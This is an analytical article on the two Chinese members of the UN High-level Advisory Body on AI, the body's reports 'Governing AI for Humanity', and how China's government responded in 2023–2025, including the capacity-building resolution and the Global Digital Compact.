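# Chinese participation in the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI and its report, "Governing AI for Humanity"

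## The advisory body and its two Chinese members

On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, to advise on the international governance of AI. It worked for 12 months and published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. Two of the members, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, came from China. Zeng is an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, and Zhang is a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law.

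Zeng and Zhang joined the body as individuals, not as representatives of China, and all 39 members shared responsibility for its two reports. The Chinese government set out its own policy elsewhere, notably in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which it issued in the same month. How independent the two members were from the state is harder to say, and depends partly on how the UN designed the body and chose its members.

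### Origin and mandate

The idea dates from the UN's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, in which Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI that would "comprise Member States", UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. Governments themselves would have held seats. The Roadmap followed a series of online round tables. Two Chinese institutions, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University, took part in the one on AI, as did eleven governments, but not China's.

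By 2023 the design had changed, and the seats would go to individuals. The Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July that year. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres welcomed calls from some states for a new UN entity to help govern AI, modelled on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said he was convening an advisory board as a first step.

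The terms of reference, annexed to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), provided for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and universities, plus a "member Secretary", with a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. All would serve "in their personal capacity". The body had to give the Secretary-General and the member states a first report analysing the options for governing AI internationally by 31 December 2023. A second report, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency. The word "may" made such recommendations optional, and the members did not recommend an agency.

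The body had no power over anyone. Its terms required it to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" and to avoid duplicating existing forums. Donors, rather than the regular UN budget, paid for its small secretariat.

### How the UN chose the members

Guterres chose the members from nominations by member states and a public call. Anyone could answer the call, and experts could nominate themselves until 31 August 2023, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The UN received more than 2,000 nominations and picked members from 33 countries, according to its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

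No available source shows who nominated Zeng or Zhang. Beijing, a university or a foreign colleague may have proposed one or both of them, or they may have applied on their own. A government nomination would be the most direct evidence that China helped fill the seats. Without that evidence, the claim that Beijing sent the two is no better supported than the claim that it was not involved.

Zeng was already well known to the UN. Britain, then president of the Security Council, had invited him to brief the July 2023 debate at which Guterres announced the board, and he had served for years on expert groups at two UN agencies. Zhang's official UN biography lists no earlier UN work. Her knowledge of Chinese AI regulation is a plausible reason she was chosen, but that is a guess.

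*Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the list the UN published at the launch, gives a country for every member except Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy. It lists three members from the United States, two each from China, India and Japan, and one from nearly every other country represented. These counts understate the American presence, because the UN listed a Google executive under Zimbabwe, a Microsoft executive under New Zealand and an OpenAI executive under Albania. Both Chinese members were academics, and no member worked for a Chinese company.

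### Zeng Yi

Zeng works on brain-inspired AI, which tries to build AI on principles drawn from the brain and the mind. He directs a laboratory for it at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and also directs the academy's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Much of his public work has been on ethics. According to the site of BrainCog, his brain-inspired AI project, he joined the World Health Organization's expert group on AI in health in 2019 and the AI ethics group at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in 2020. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who also joined the advisory body, led that UNESCO group when it drafted the agency's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. *Yi Zeng*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also lists him as a non-resident fellow there.

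Zeng's fullest statement of his views before the advisory body existed was his July 2023 briefing to the Security Council, which he introduced as his "personal view". Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, spoke for China later in the same meeting and thanked Zeng and the other outside briefer, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

Zeng argued that present AI systems process information and seem intelligent but understand nothing, so nobody can trust them as responsible agents. He concluded that AI should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between states, where it might amplify deception and distrust. He also concluded that humans must have real control over every weapon system that uses AI, which an operator does not have when faced with more information than a person can absorb, and that humans should keep the final decision on nuclear weapons.

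He then told the Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. Zeng thinks today's AI is not truly intelligent, and he sees its lack of understanding as part of the near-term danger, because a system could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what a human, or death, is. He did not explain how that exploitation would lead to extinction. The long-term risk comes from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Zeng said that nobody has yet given such a system a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one may take decades. He added that people may need to change how they treat one another and other species, seemingly because a superintelligence might treat humans as humans treat weaker creatures. In a March 2024 interview he made this point directly, comparing a superintelligence's view of humans to the human view of ants.

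His proposals were modest compared with the threat he described. He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security, arguing that experts would agree on scientific questions more easily than diplomats, and he said that the UN "must play a central role" in creating a framework for AI. His own version of the speech, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), differs in places from the UN record. In his version, he warns of AI "replacing" humankind as well as extinguishing it. Both versions end with an appeal to a shared future for all, which echoes the "community with a shared future", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy.

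Zeng had already warned of extinction in May 2023, when he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 370 experts and industry figures signed at the launch, and TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted only three from China, Zeng and two researchers from Tsinghua University, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan. He also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. It compiled the memo to show that China would cooperate, so its selection of evidence leans towards that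 conclusion. But the signature is public record, and the memo also shows that Zeng's position has changed little. In April 2026, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, he said that there was still no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

His emphasis has shifted somewhat on the UN's role. By October 2025 he was warning against expecting one platform to solve every problem, according to CGTN's *Expert* (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's report on one of its own programmes. He said groups such as the G20 and BRICS would handle their own challenges, and the UN's task was to inspire them and connect their efforts. This still gives the UN a central role, though a looser one than setting up a framework itself.

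Zeng's posts in China have meanwhile shifted towards AI safety. He is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) listed him as its dean in April 2025. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* notes that he also directs a Beijing laboratory for "safe AI and superalignment". Superalignment is the problem of keeping systems smarter than people in line with human aims. The Beijing institute is separate from the China AI Safety & Development Association, which MIRI describes as China's own AI safety institute and where Zeng is one of several senior figures. In June 2025 he chaired a Beijing seminar, organised by the World Internet Conference, at which more than 20 experts discussed a draft report on frameworks for global AI safety. China Daily (2025) identified him as co-chair of the conference's AI committee.

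### Zhang Linghan

Zhang came to AI from internet law. Her books cover the regulation of algorithms and liability for harm to virtual property, and China's National Social Science Foundation has funded her research on algorithms and AI governance. She has been a visiting scholar at Cornell University. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also credits her with years of work on legislation.

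Her influence comes mainly from that work. China began issuing binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, before other countries, and TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024) attributes much of the country's progress in AI regulation to her. She is the first-listed author of a draft comprehensive AI law that was circulating by March 2024. The magazine also describes her as outspoken about the need for states to regulate military AI and the right of countries of every size to a say in global standards.

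Two weeks after the UN named the advisory body, Zhang gave a long interview to Global Times, an English-language newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, published as *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023). She said that AI risks cross borders whether or not governments get along, while countries differ widely in how developed their AI is and in their experience of regulating it. She concluded that China, the United States and Europe should cooperate where they already agree. For example, she said the American executive order on AI, issued days earlier, resembled Chinese rules in using watermarks to identify AI-generated content and in requiring companies to assess their systems in advance.

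Her account of risk was more concrete than Zeng's. She argued that models pose different risks in different languages. Developers of a Chinese chatbot have to screen for ambiguity, sarcasm and slang that may carry insults, and the further a language is from English, the more care it needs. Her explanation, that models such as ChatGPT operate in English and translate for everyone else, is too simple, since these models learn from text in many languages and write Chinese directly. But a safety test in English can still miss problems that occur in Chinese.

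The paper also asked Zhang about a *Financial Times* report that several Chinese scientists had joined Western scholars in calling for an international regulator and for mandatory registration and auditing of advanced systems. The *Financial Times* had interpreted this as an early sign of China's likely stance. Zhang said it was "still too early" to discuss what kind of regulator to build while countries were negotiating, but that mechanisms under the UN were the most likely to produce consensus. Seven months later, at a seminar in June 2024, she went further and said that the UN should be the most important international organisation in the field.

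In February 2025 she attended the AI summit in Paris and found that the mood had changed. She told Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the same newspaper, that countries were now anxious to develop AI quickly and that American talk of keeping "dominance" had annoyed many of them. She saw no clear leader in safety governance, because the United States was withdrawing from it and Britain was too weak to lead, and she asked who would take over. She also hoped that Chinese technologies and initiatives would win more respect abroad.

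### Where the two differ

Both experts want the UN at the centre of AI governance, but for different reasons. Zeng argues that if a superintelligence could end humanity, every country has a stake in preventing it, and a few rich states have no standing to decide for the rest. Zhang's reason, which would apply even if extinction were impossible, is that countries are most likely to agree at the UN, because their rules differ and each government will accept only what is compatible with its own.

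Zhang and Zeng also read Chinese opinion differently. When asked why people in China voice less concern about advanced AI than people in the West, Zhang said that China was still a follower in the industry and that the leaders would naturally worry more. She added that security had always been a key word in Chinese AI law. By then, Zeng had signed two international warnings that few others from China signed. Readers would get quite different pictures of China depending on which of the two they took as typical of Chinese experts.

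### Personal capacity and national representation

Both members have ties to the Chinese state beyond their jobs at public institutions. Zeng has been on the Ministry of Science and Technology's governance committee for next-generation AI since 2019, and on the AI committee of the national body for ethics in science and technology since 2020. Zhang is an expert member of a committee at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Digital Enterprise Show's *Linghan Zhang*, a 2024 speaker biography, she also sits on the cybersecurity legal advisory committee of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Her UN biography doesn't list that post, possibly because she was appointed after it was written.

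*Global Times* reported Zhang as saying she felt "incredibly honored to represent China" and to share the country's expertise in AI governance. Taken literally, this conflicts with serving in a personal capacity. But the words are the reporter's paraphrase, and the same article describes all the members as "representing 33 countries", so "represent" may be the newspaper's usual wording. An American website, Women of Color, used similar language when Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, joined the body. Its headline was *Alondra Nelson has been chosen as a U.S. representative*.

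In its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI states that members took part "not as representatives of their respective organizations", a statement that does not mention countries. The UN wanted regional balance and advertised the number of countries members came from, so nationality clearly counted in the selection, even though members were not supposed to take instructions from any government.

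Members from other countries had government or industry ties as close as those of the two Chinese members, and often closer. Seven worked directly for the executive branch of a government when the UN announced the body, and four held senior posts at large technology companies.

| Member | Post in October 2023 | Country on the UN list |
|---|---|---|
| Omar Sultan Al Olama | Minister of State for AI | United Arab Emirates |
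| Carme Artigas (co-chair) | Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI | Spain |
| Anna Christmann | Aerospace Coordinator, federal government | Germany |
| Haksoo Ko | Chairman, Personal Information Protection Commission | Republic of Korea |
| He Ruimin | Chief AI Officer of the government | Singapore |
| Estela Aranha | Special adviser to the justice minister | Brazil |
| Philip Thigo | Adviser to the government | Kenya |
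| James Manyika (co-chair) | Senior Vice President, Google-Alphabet | Zimbabwe |
| Natasha Crampton | Chief Responsible AI Officer, Microsoft | New Zealand |
| Mira Murati | Chief Technology Officer, OpenAI | Albania |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief Technology Officer, Sony | Japan |
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China |
| Zhang Linghan | Professor, China University of Political Science and Law | China |

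Another member sat in the Saudi consultative assembly, and another worked for a Mexican Supreme Court justice. Advisory seats like those of Zeng and Zhang were also common. Arisa Ema served on the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, and Manyika was vice chair of the US National AI Advisory Committee. By formal position, the two Chinese members were further from government than a serving minister and further from the AI industry than the company executives.

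An academic in China may face worse consequences for publicly contradicting the government than one in Tokyo or at Stanford would, and a list of formal posts can't measure that difference. No available source documents Beijing instructing Zeng or Zhang, or either of them disagreeing with Beijing inside the body. The best evidence of an independent line is Zeng's signature on the pause letter. MIRI searched for official Chinese statements that would support international restraint on AI, and none of those it collected asks for a pause.

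Zhang's public remarks are much closer to official policy. In the *Global Times* interview, she moved between her own analysis and statements of what China supports. She also praised the principles of the Global AI Governance Initiative and said they were reflected in the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union had just signed at Britain's AI safety summit. This is weak evidence that officials directed what she said, because she had spent years helping to write Chinese AI rules and would have had her own reasons to think them sound.

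## Chinese input to the interim and final reports, 2023 to 2024

The Chinese government set out its position on AI governance in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. China's internet regulator posted the text on 18 October, eight days before Guterres convened the advisory body. Beijing therefore cannot have taken its position from the body's two reports, but it is much harder to establish whether the reports drew on any of that position.

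### China's position when drafting began

In the initiative, China called on governments to pursue AI development and security (*anquan*, which also means safety) together. It said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it wanted developing countries to have a larger voice in governing it. It also opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt AI supply chains. The text names no country, but the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

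China also supported discussing, within the UN, the creation of an international institution to govern AI. The institution was meant to coordinate major questions of AI development, security and governance, according to Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*, an article on the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance. This position was cautious because China backed a discussion, and coordination is a much weaker power than inspection or enforcement.

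### What the advisory body proposed

The members had about two months to write their first report. In the United Nations' *Interim Report* (2023), they proposed five principles:

1. Govern AI inclusively, by and for the benefit of all.
2. Govern it in the public interest.
3. Build AI governance in step with data governance, and promote shared pools of public data.
4. Make governance universal and networked, with companies, academia and civil society taking part alongside governments.
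5. Anchor it in the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

They also listed seven functions that international governance should perform, from the softest, scientific assessment, to the hardest, compliance and accountability. They divided these into 15 tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. Regular scientific assessment might take six to twelve months, while enforcement, emergency response and verification would each take more than three years. They did not specify which institutions should carry out the tasks.

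After nine more months of consultation and drafting, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made seven recommendations:

1. An independent international scientific panel, which would report every year on what AI can do, its risks and the points on which scientists agree.
2. A policy dialogue, held twice a year, for governments and other stakeholders to compare their approaches and share information about serious incidents.
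3. A standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and identify gaps.
4. A capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres offering training, computing power and data.
5. A global fund to help countries that cannot obtain these things for themselves.
6. A global framework for AI training data, covering where data comes from, how developers may use it and how countries can exchange it.
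7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

### Recorded Chinese contacts

The most concrete Chinese item in the interim report is China's interim measures on AI services, its 2023 rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The measures were one of nine existing governance initiatives that the members compared to look for gaps. The others included the EU's AI Act, the American executive order and the OECD's principles. Zhang, who knew Chinese AI regulation well, may have suggested the measures, but any careful survey would have covered them because they were among the first binding rules of their kind. The members did not identify anything they took from the measures, and they did not mention the Global AI Governance Initiative.

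The advisory body then spent the first half of 2024 consulting. An annex to the final report lists 47 engagements, two of them on Chinese territory. Staff from the office of the UN technology envoy, which housed the body's secretariat, visited China on 9–12 April, and the United Nations University held an AI conference in Macau on 24–25 April. The annex gives the dates of the visit but no names, agenda or account of the discussions, so it does not show what Chinese officials or experts asked for.

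American institutions had more entries on the same list, including a visit to Silicon Valley, events at Wharton and Stanford, and a presentation to the US government's National AI Advisory Committee. The body also briefed UN member states as a group at least three times, which gave Chinese diplomats another chance to comment.

Written comments would be better evidence, because readers could compare their wording with the final text. The body received more than 250 submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The final report gives these totals but does not break them down by country.

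The envoy's office also surveyed experts on AI risk in May 2024. Of the 348 respondents, 14 (4%) were Chinese nationals, compared with 14 from Canada, 16 from India and 72 from the United States. The organisers invited people from their own networks and those of the advisory body, and asked them to answer as individuals. They published the results by region, so the Chinese answers are combined with those of 49 other people from Asia and the Pacific. That group was less worried than Western respondents about AI harms growing over the next 18 months, but this is little evidence of what Chinese experts think and no evidence of Beijing's position.

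### Comparing the texts

| Subject | China's initiative, October 2023 | Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | Discuss a governing institution within the UN | The UN as the foundation for collective action | Panel, dialogue and office under the UN |
| Participation | Equal rights for all countries, more voice for developing ones | All countries, large or small, take part | Dialogue open to all member states |
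| Capacity-building | Help for developing countries | Shared data, computing power and training | Network of centres and a global fund |
| Human rights law | Not an anchor | Part of the fifth principle | Basis for all seven recommendations |
| Companies and civil society | May take part, but equal rights belong to countries | Collaboration with them is a principle | Places in the dialogue, standards exchange and fund |
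| Export controls | Opposes unilateral measures | Not mentioned | In none of the recommendations |
| Agency with enforcement powers | Not requested | Hard functions possible in the long term | Not recommended for now |

The closest agreement is on participation. The members examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only the seven G7 countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries belonged to none. They concluded that such groups could not govern a global technology by themselves. This conclusion helps China, which is outside both the G7 and the OECD and has long preferred the UN, but it helps the 118 countries at least as much.

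On capacity-building, the texts share an aim but seem to classify China differently. Beijing speaks as a developing country, but the members wrote that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. The ranking they cited had Chinese machines in its top 100, so they can hardly have counted China as developing. The official Chinese edition, the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), also puts low- and middle-income countries' share of private capital for AI projects that support the Sustainable Development Goals at 25%, with more than 90% of that share in China. A fund for countries short of computing power would probably treat China as a donor or supplier rather than a recipient.

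China's initiative and the advisory body's reports differ most clearly on human rights. The initiative starts from "people-centred" AI and respect for people's rights and interests, but does not make international human rights law the basis of governance. The advisory body did so in December 2023 and went further in 2024. It reported that its fifth principle, which includes human rights law, had drawn the strongest support in the consultations, including from governments. It also wrote that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance" and applied that commitment to every recommendation. The Chinese edition keeps the human rights wording in the recommendations on the policy dialogue and the capacity network.

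This is partly a difference of emphasis. In March 2024, China joined the consensus on the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which the United States had proposed and which also refers to human rights. But some passages go well beyond what Beijing probably wanted. Chinese police use facial recognition widely, for instance, yet the interim report notes that many jurisdictions regard police use of real-time biometric surveillance as an unacceptable risk that violates privacy.

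The texts also differ on the role of companies and civil society. China accepted that they should take part in AI governance, but it called for equal rights and a larger voice for countries. The advisory body proposed formal roles for companies and civil society. Governments would lead one part of each policy dialogue, and companies and civil society would contribute to another. The global fund's board would include members from business, philanthropy and civil society as well as from governments and UN agencies.

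Neither report supported China on export controls, one of its main complaints. The interim report mentioned geostrategic tensions over data, computing power and talent, and a global chip shortage, but did not discuss governments blocking sales. The final report suggested that competition might in time ease "supply-chain issues" and proposed sharing existing computing power. None of its seven recommendations was for governments to lift their controls. Under its terms of reference, the body had to respect national prerogatives, and its American and Chinese members would have struggled to agree on the subject anyway.

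The members wrote that the proposed data framework would leave national and regional data protection rules intact and create no new data rights. That assurance suits China, which restricts the transfer of some data abroad, but it also suits the European Union, which has strict privacy law, so it need not reflect Chinese input.

### An international AI agency

The terms of reference left the advisory body free to propose an agency in detail. In the interim report, the members wrote that new coordination and supervisory functions were needed and "should be entrusted to a new organizational structure", but they did not specify what kind.

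By September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had settled for a small office. It explained that, according to its consultations, nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Governments would first need to agree on treaty obligations for such an agency to enforce. Member states also showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some of those consulted disagreed and asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth".

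The members also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency rests on a bargain in which countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology and guarantee that they will not use it for weapons. Inspectors can check this because nuclear programmes depend on specific materials and facilities, many of them under state control. AI has far more uses, and private companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. The members added that AI weapons would be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide, so the weapons side of the bargain would not transfer easily. Their objection holds, because easily hidden weapons would make inspection harder and inspectors would have far more places to look.

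They did name conditions under which governments might reconsider:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of superintelligence, which they said today's systems did not show.

"Governing AI for Humanity" also warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI, a response that waited for a threat to emerge might come too late. It proposed that experts keep watch and that the scientific panel commission research on the question. But it set no measure for deciding when a threshold had been crossed. Any decision to start negotiations would rest with member states, which could decline to act even if they agreed that the warning signs had appeared.

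Beijing had supported discussing an institution, and the final report does so. The proposed AI office would also do some of the coordinating that China had in mind, though with less authority than a separate institution might have. The outcome was therefore not a defeat for China, which had not asked for an agency that could inspect laboratories or punish violations. The final report does not identify which governments were unenthusiastic about such an agency.

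The result is also close to Zhang's view in November 2023 that it was too early to discuss what kind of regulator to build. The threshold of superintelligence fits Zeng's warnings, and a footnote on fears of extinction cites a one-sentence statement that he had signed, but another member, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had signed it too. The seven recommendations do not include the working group on AI for peace and security that Zeng had proposed to the Security Council, and the members wanted the AI office to focus on civilian uses.

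### Agreement and influence

Evidence that Chinese participants changed the reports would have to come from an early draft, a proposed amendment or an account from someone who was present. The advisory body deliberated in private. Its members held more than 100 online discussions and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. The interim report names five working groups, including one on norms and values and one on international institutions, but does not list their members. Neither report includes minutes or votes.

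The members' names on the reports do not settle the matter either, because both reports represent a "majority consensus" and no member had to endorse every point. Zeng or Zhang may have opposed the human rights passages, supported them or helped write them. The same uncertainty applies to passages that seem closer to Chinese views. In the interim report, the members warned that current AI systems could threaten language diversity, a subject close to Zhang's argument that models pose different risks in different languages. They also wanted room for different regulatory approaches and said that governance should meet countries "where they are". Members from Africa, Latin America or elsewhere in Asia had equally good reasons to ask for these things.

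The body would probably have recommended something on capacity-building even without Chinese members, because many other governments wanted what China wanted. Developing countries had their own interest in computing power, training and a say in AI governance, and Guterres had his own reasons to favour a larger UN role.

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on capacity-building. The advisory body cited it in the final report two months later, together with the American resolution, and took the pair as a sign that leading AI nations accepted the need for wider representation. The final report therefore clearly reflects Chinese government action. But the body cannot have got the idea of capacity-building from the resolution, because it was already one of the 15 tasks in the interim report seven months earlier. At most, the resolution may have reassured the members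 that governments would support capacity-building.

Jiang and Jiang, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, make the stronger claim that China's growing influence in UN AI governance shows partly in its textual contributions to key documents and agendas. This is plainly true of the July 2024 resolution, which China proposed. They also discuss the advisory body's capacity-building recommendations and membership, but they identify no passage of Chinese origin in its work and do not mention that two of its members were Chinese.

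Their article calls for China to play a larger part at the UN, so they had good reason to cite an example if they knew of one. But they were surveying the whole UN system and may not have looked closely at how the body drafted its reports, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that Zeng and Zhang had little effect. The article's general claim is no evidence that the two had a large effect.

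## Official Chinese responses, July 2024 to July 2025

The advisory body released its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, their own text on digital technology and AI, at a UN summit. Chinese officials spoke repeatedly about AI governance that month and over the following year, and argued publicly for governing AI through the UN, but none of their available statements mentions the final report. They praised the Compact and a resolution that China had brought to the General Assembly in July 2024. An official may have commented on the report at a less prominent briefing or in a closed meeting.

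### What officials said

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China* (2024), written for the summit and the new General Assembly session, a few hours before the report came out. The paper was therefore not a response to the report, but it shows what Beijing wanted at the time. The ministry supported the UN as the "main channel" in global AI governance and backed "the establishment of an international AI governance agency" within the UN. This went further than the October 2023 initiative, which had supported only discussing such an institution. On paper it also went further than the small office proposed by the advisory body, although the agency's job was still to coordinate.

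Foreign Minister Wang Yi devoted one sentence to AI governance in his 23 September speech to the Summit of the Future, *Bearing in Mind Our Common Future and Jointly Building a Better Tomorrow* (2024). The sentence repeated the "main channel" phrase and announced a Chinese plan for capacity-building. CGTN (2024) reported that ministry spokesperson Lin Jian welcomed the Compact the same day and called its measures "consistent with" China's data security initiative and its Global AI Governance Initiative.

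Other governments discussed the advisory body's proposals in the General Assembly debate of 7 October, which makes China's silence on them more noticeable. According to the UN's verbatim record, the European Union said the body's proposed global fund was only one possible way to pay for capacity-building. The United States said that it did not support a new UN AI office and that nothing in the Compact required one. Cuba urged Guterres to propose an AI fund without delay. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said that no small group of countries should monopolise the governance of new technologies and that the UN should lead on AI, but he took no position on the fund or the office.

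That month, China's delegation to the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, gave a short history of AI governance in a statement on emerging technologies, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024). The history covered Xi's initiative, the July resolution and Wang's plan, but did not mention the advisory body.

The simplest explanation for the silence is that 39 individuals wrote the final report, while states agreed to the resolution and the Compact. Beijing also had its own proposals to promote. It may also have wanted to avoid the report's human rights passages, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Lin welcomed the Compact, which is also based on universal human rights.

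### State media and think tanks

Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered the report on release day. *UN releases report on global AI governance* (2024) summarized it neutrally, drawing partly on Reuters, and quoted Guterres but no Chinese official. The article mentioned human rights in its second paragraph and described six of the seven recommendations. It left out the scientific panel, probably because of hurried editing.

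Nine days later Global Times ran an opinion piece, *China's Capacity Building Action Plan provides strong support to UN's AI vision* (2024). The author's name is missing, but the positions listed for the author, including membership of the advisory body, fit only Zeng. He praised Wang's plan as a consensus between the Chinese government and the country's AI researchers and companies, and tied it to the July resolution and the Compact. He did not mention the final report he had just helped write. Zeng publicly supported government policy while using his UN title, but the piece doesn't show whether anyone asked him to.

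The clearest Chinese praise for "Governing AI for Humanity" came from think tanks. The *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences wrote with 14 other institutions for the World Internet Conference in November 2024, lists it among the UN's achievements. Zhang's university was one of the co-authors, and others belong to government ministries, so the document is close to official thinking but is not a government statement. It credits the advisory body with "action plans to enhance global cooperation" but does not assess the seven recommendations. Like the Foreign Ministry, the 15 institutions wanted a UN body to coordinate AI governance.

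### Capacity-building at the UN

China's main project at the UN in this period was capacity-building. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 by consensus. It calls on the UN system to do more to help countries, especially developing ones, gain AI skills and resources. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* notes that the United States supported the resolution and that Fu said it complemented the more general American resolution of March.

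An earlier draft was more combative. *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (Lynch, 2024), an article for the development news site Devex, reported that the draft circulating in May did not mention human rights. It stressed sovereign equality and non-interference, and expressed "deep concern" about unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for sanctions that states impose on their own authority. American and European diplomats called the draft unbalanced, and the United States said it would oppose any language challenging its right to impose sanctions. China probably dropped or softened that language to win American support.

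On 25 September China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting on the subject at UN headquarters, with representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations. In his remarks, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), Wang presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All and said that 143 states had co-sponsored the July resolution. The plan sets goals for infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety. It also lists ten actions for China, most of which China says it "is ready" to take, such as building joint laboratories, developing language data and sharing its methods for testing AI. The firmest commitment was to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China's ambassador sent the plan to Guterres in a letter dated 15 October for circulation as a General Assembly document.

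In December China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends, an informal caucus of states with a shared interest. In May, Fu (2025) reported in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that China had held two seminars since the resolution, for more than 180 participants from over 40 countries. China and Zambia had also asked UN members what they wanted from the group. Jiang and Jiang count three editions of the workshop that China runs with the UN. Other courses may count towards the ten China promised, so these figures do not show that China missed its target.

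Like the advisory body's proposed capacity development network, the Chinese programme mainly offers training, data and infrastructure, but the two differ in who decides. The network would have linked UN-affiliated centres, while China's plan consists of offers from one government and its companies. The Group of Friends has no centres or computers of its own. A Chinese institution could serve as one of the network's centres, but Beijing did not present its plan as a contribution to the network.

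The plan is further from the proposed global fund. China urged all parties to invest more in capacity-building, but did not name a sum or offer to pay into a shared fund. A donor that runs its own programme chooses who benefits and can favour its own technology, whereas the global fund's mixed board would have made those choices. Others also preferred to keep control. Google announced a separate $120 million fund for AI education and training at the summit, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's slides on the report's reception.

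### The Global Digital Compact

Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September as an annex to the Pact for the Future, which Just Security describes as non-binding. In paragraph 56, member states promised to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These were the first two of the advisory body's seven recommendations, with some changes. For example, the body had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but governments agreed to hold it alongside existing UN meetings. They left the details of the panel and the dialogue to later negotiations, which ended with a General Assembly resolution in August 2025.

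The final report cannot have been the only source of these commitments. China's position paper, which went online before the report, already described a global dialogue as part of the Compact. Diplomats and the advisory body had worked in parallel for months, and the body's 2023 interim report had proposed regular scientific assessment. The body's influence is clearest in paragraph 63 of the Compact, where governments asked Guterres to consider its proposed global fund when developing voluntary ways to finance capacity-building.

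| Recommendation | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Commitment to establish it | Supports its early operation |
| Policy dialogue | Commitment to start it | Supports its early operation |
| Standards exchange | Standards bodies should work together | More dialogue among standards bodies |
| Capacity development network | Partnerships for capacity-building | Joint laboratories, training and shared data |
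| Global fund | One input to voluntary financing options | Not mentioned |
| Data framework | Cooperation on high-quality data sets | Explore a global platform for sharing data |
| UN AI office | Guterres to propose a broader digital office | Not mentioned |

Lin said that China had taken part in the negotiations throughout and played an important role in the Compact's adoption. According to Lynch, who saw a 76-page compilation of governments' amendments, China wanted the text in spring 2024 to call on states to eliminate online content that endangers national security or promotes separatism. It also proposed language opposing unilateral coercive measures, which would have covered American controls on AI chips, and recognising economic development as the "primary and basic human right". China and six other states, including Cuba, Iran and Saudi Arabia, tried to delete a planned UN service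 that would advise governments on human rights and technology. Japan also wanted to delete the service, though it was sceptical of new AI institutions in general.

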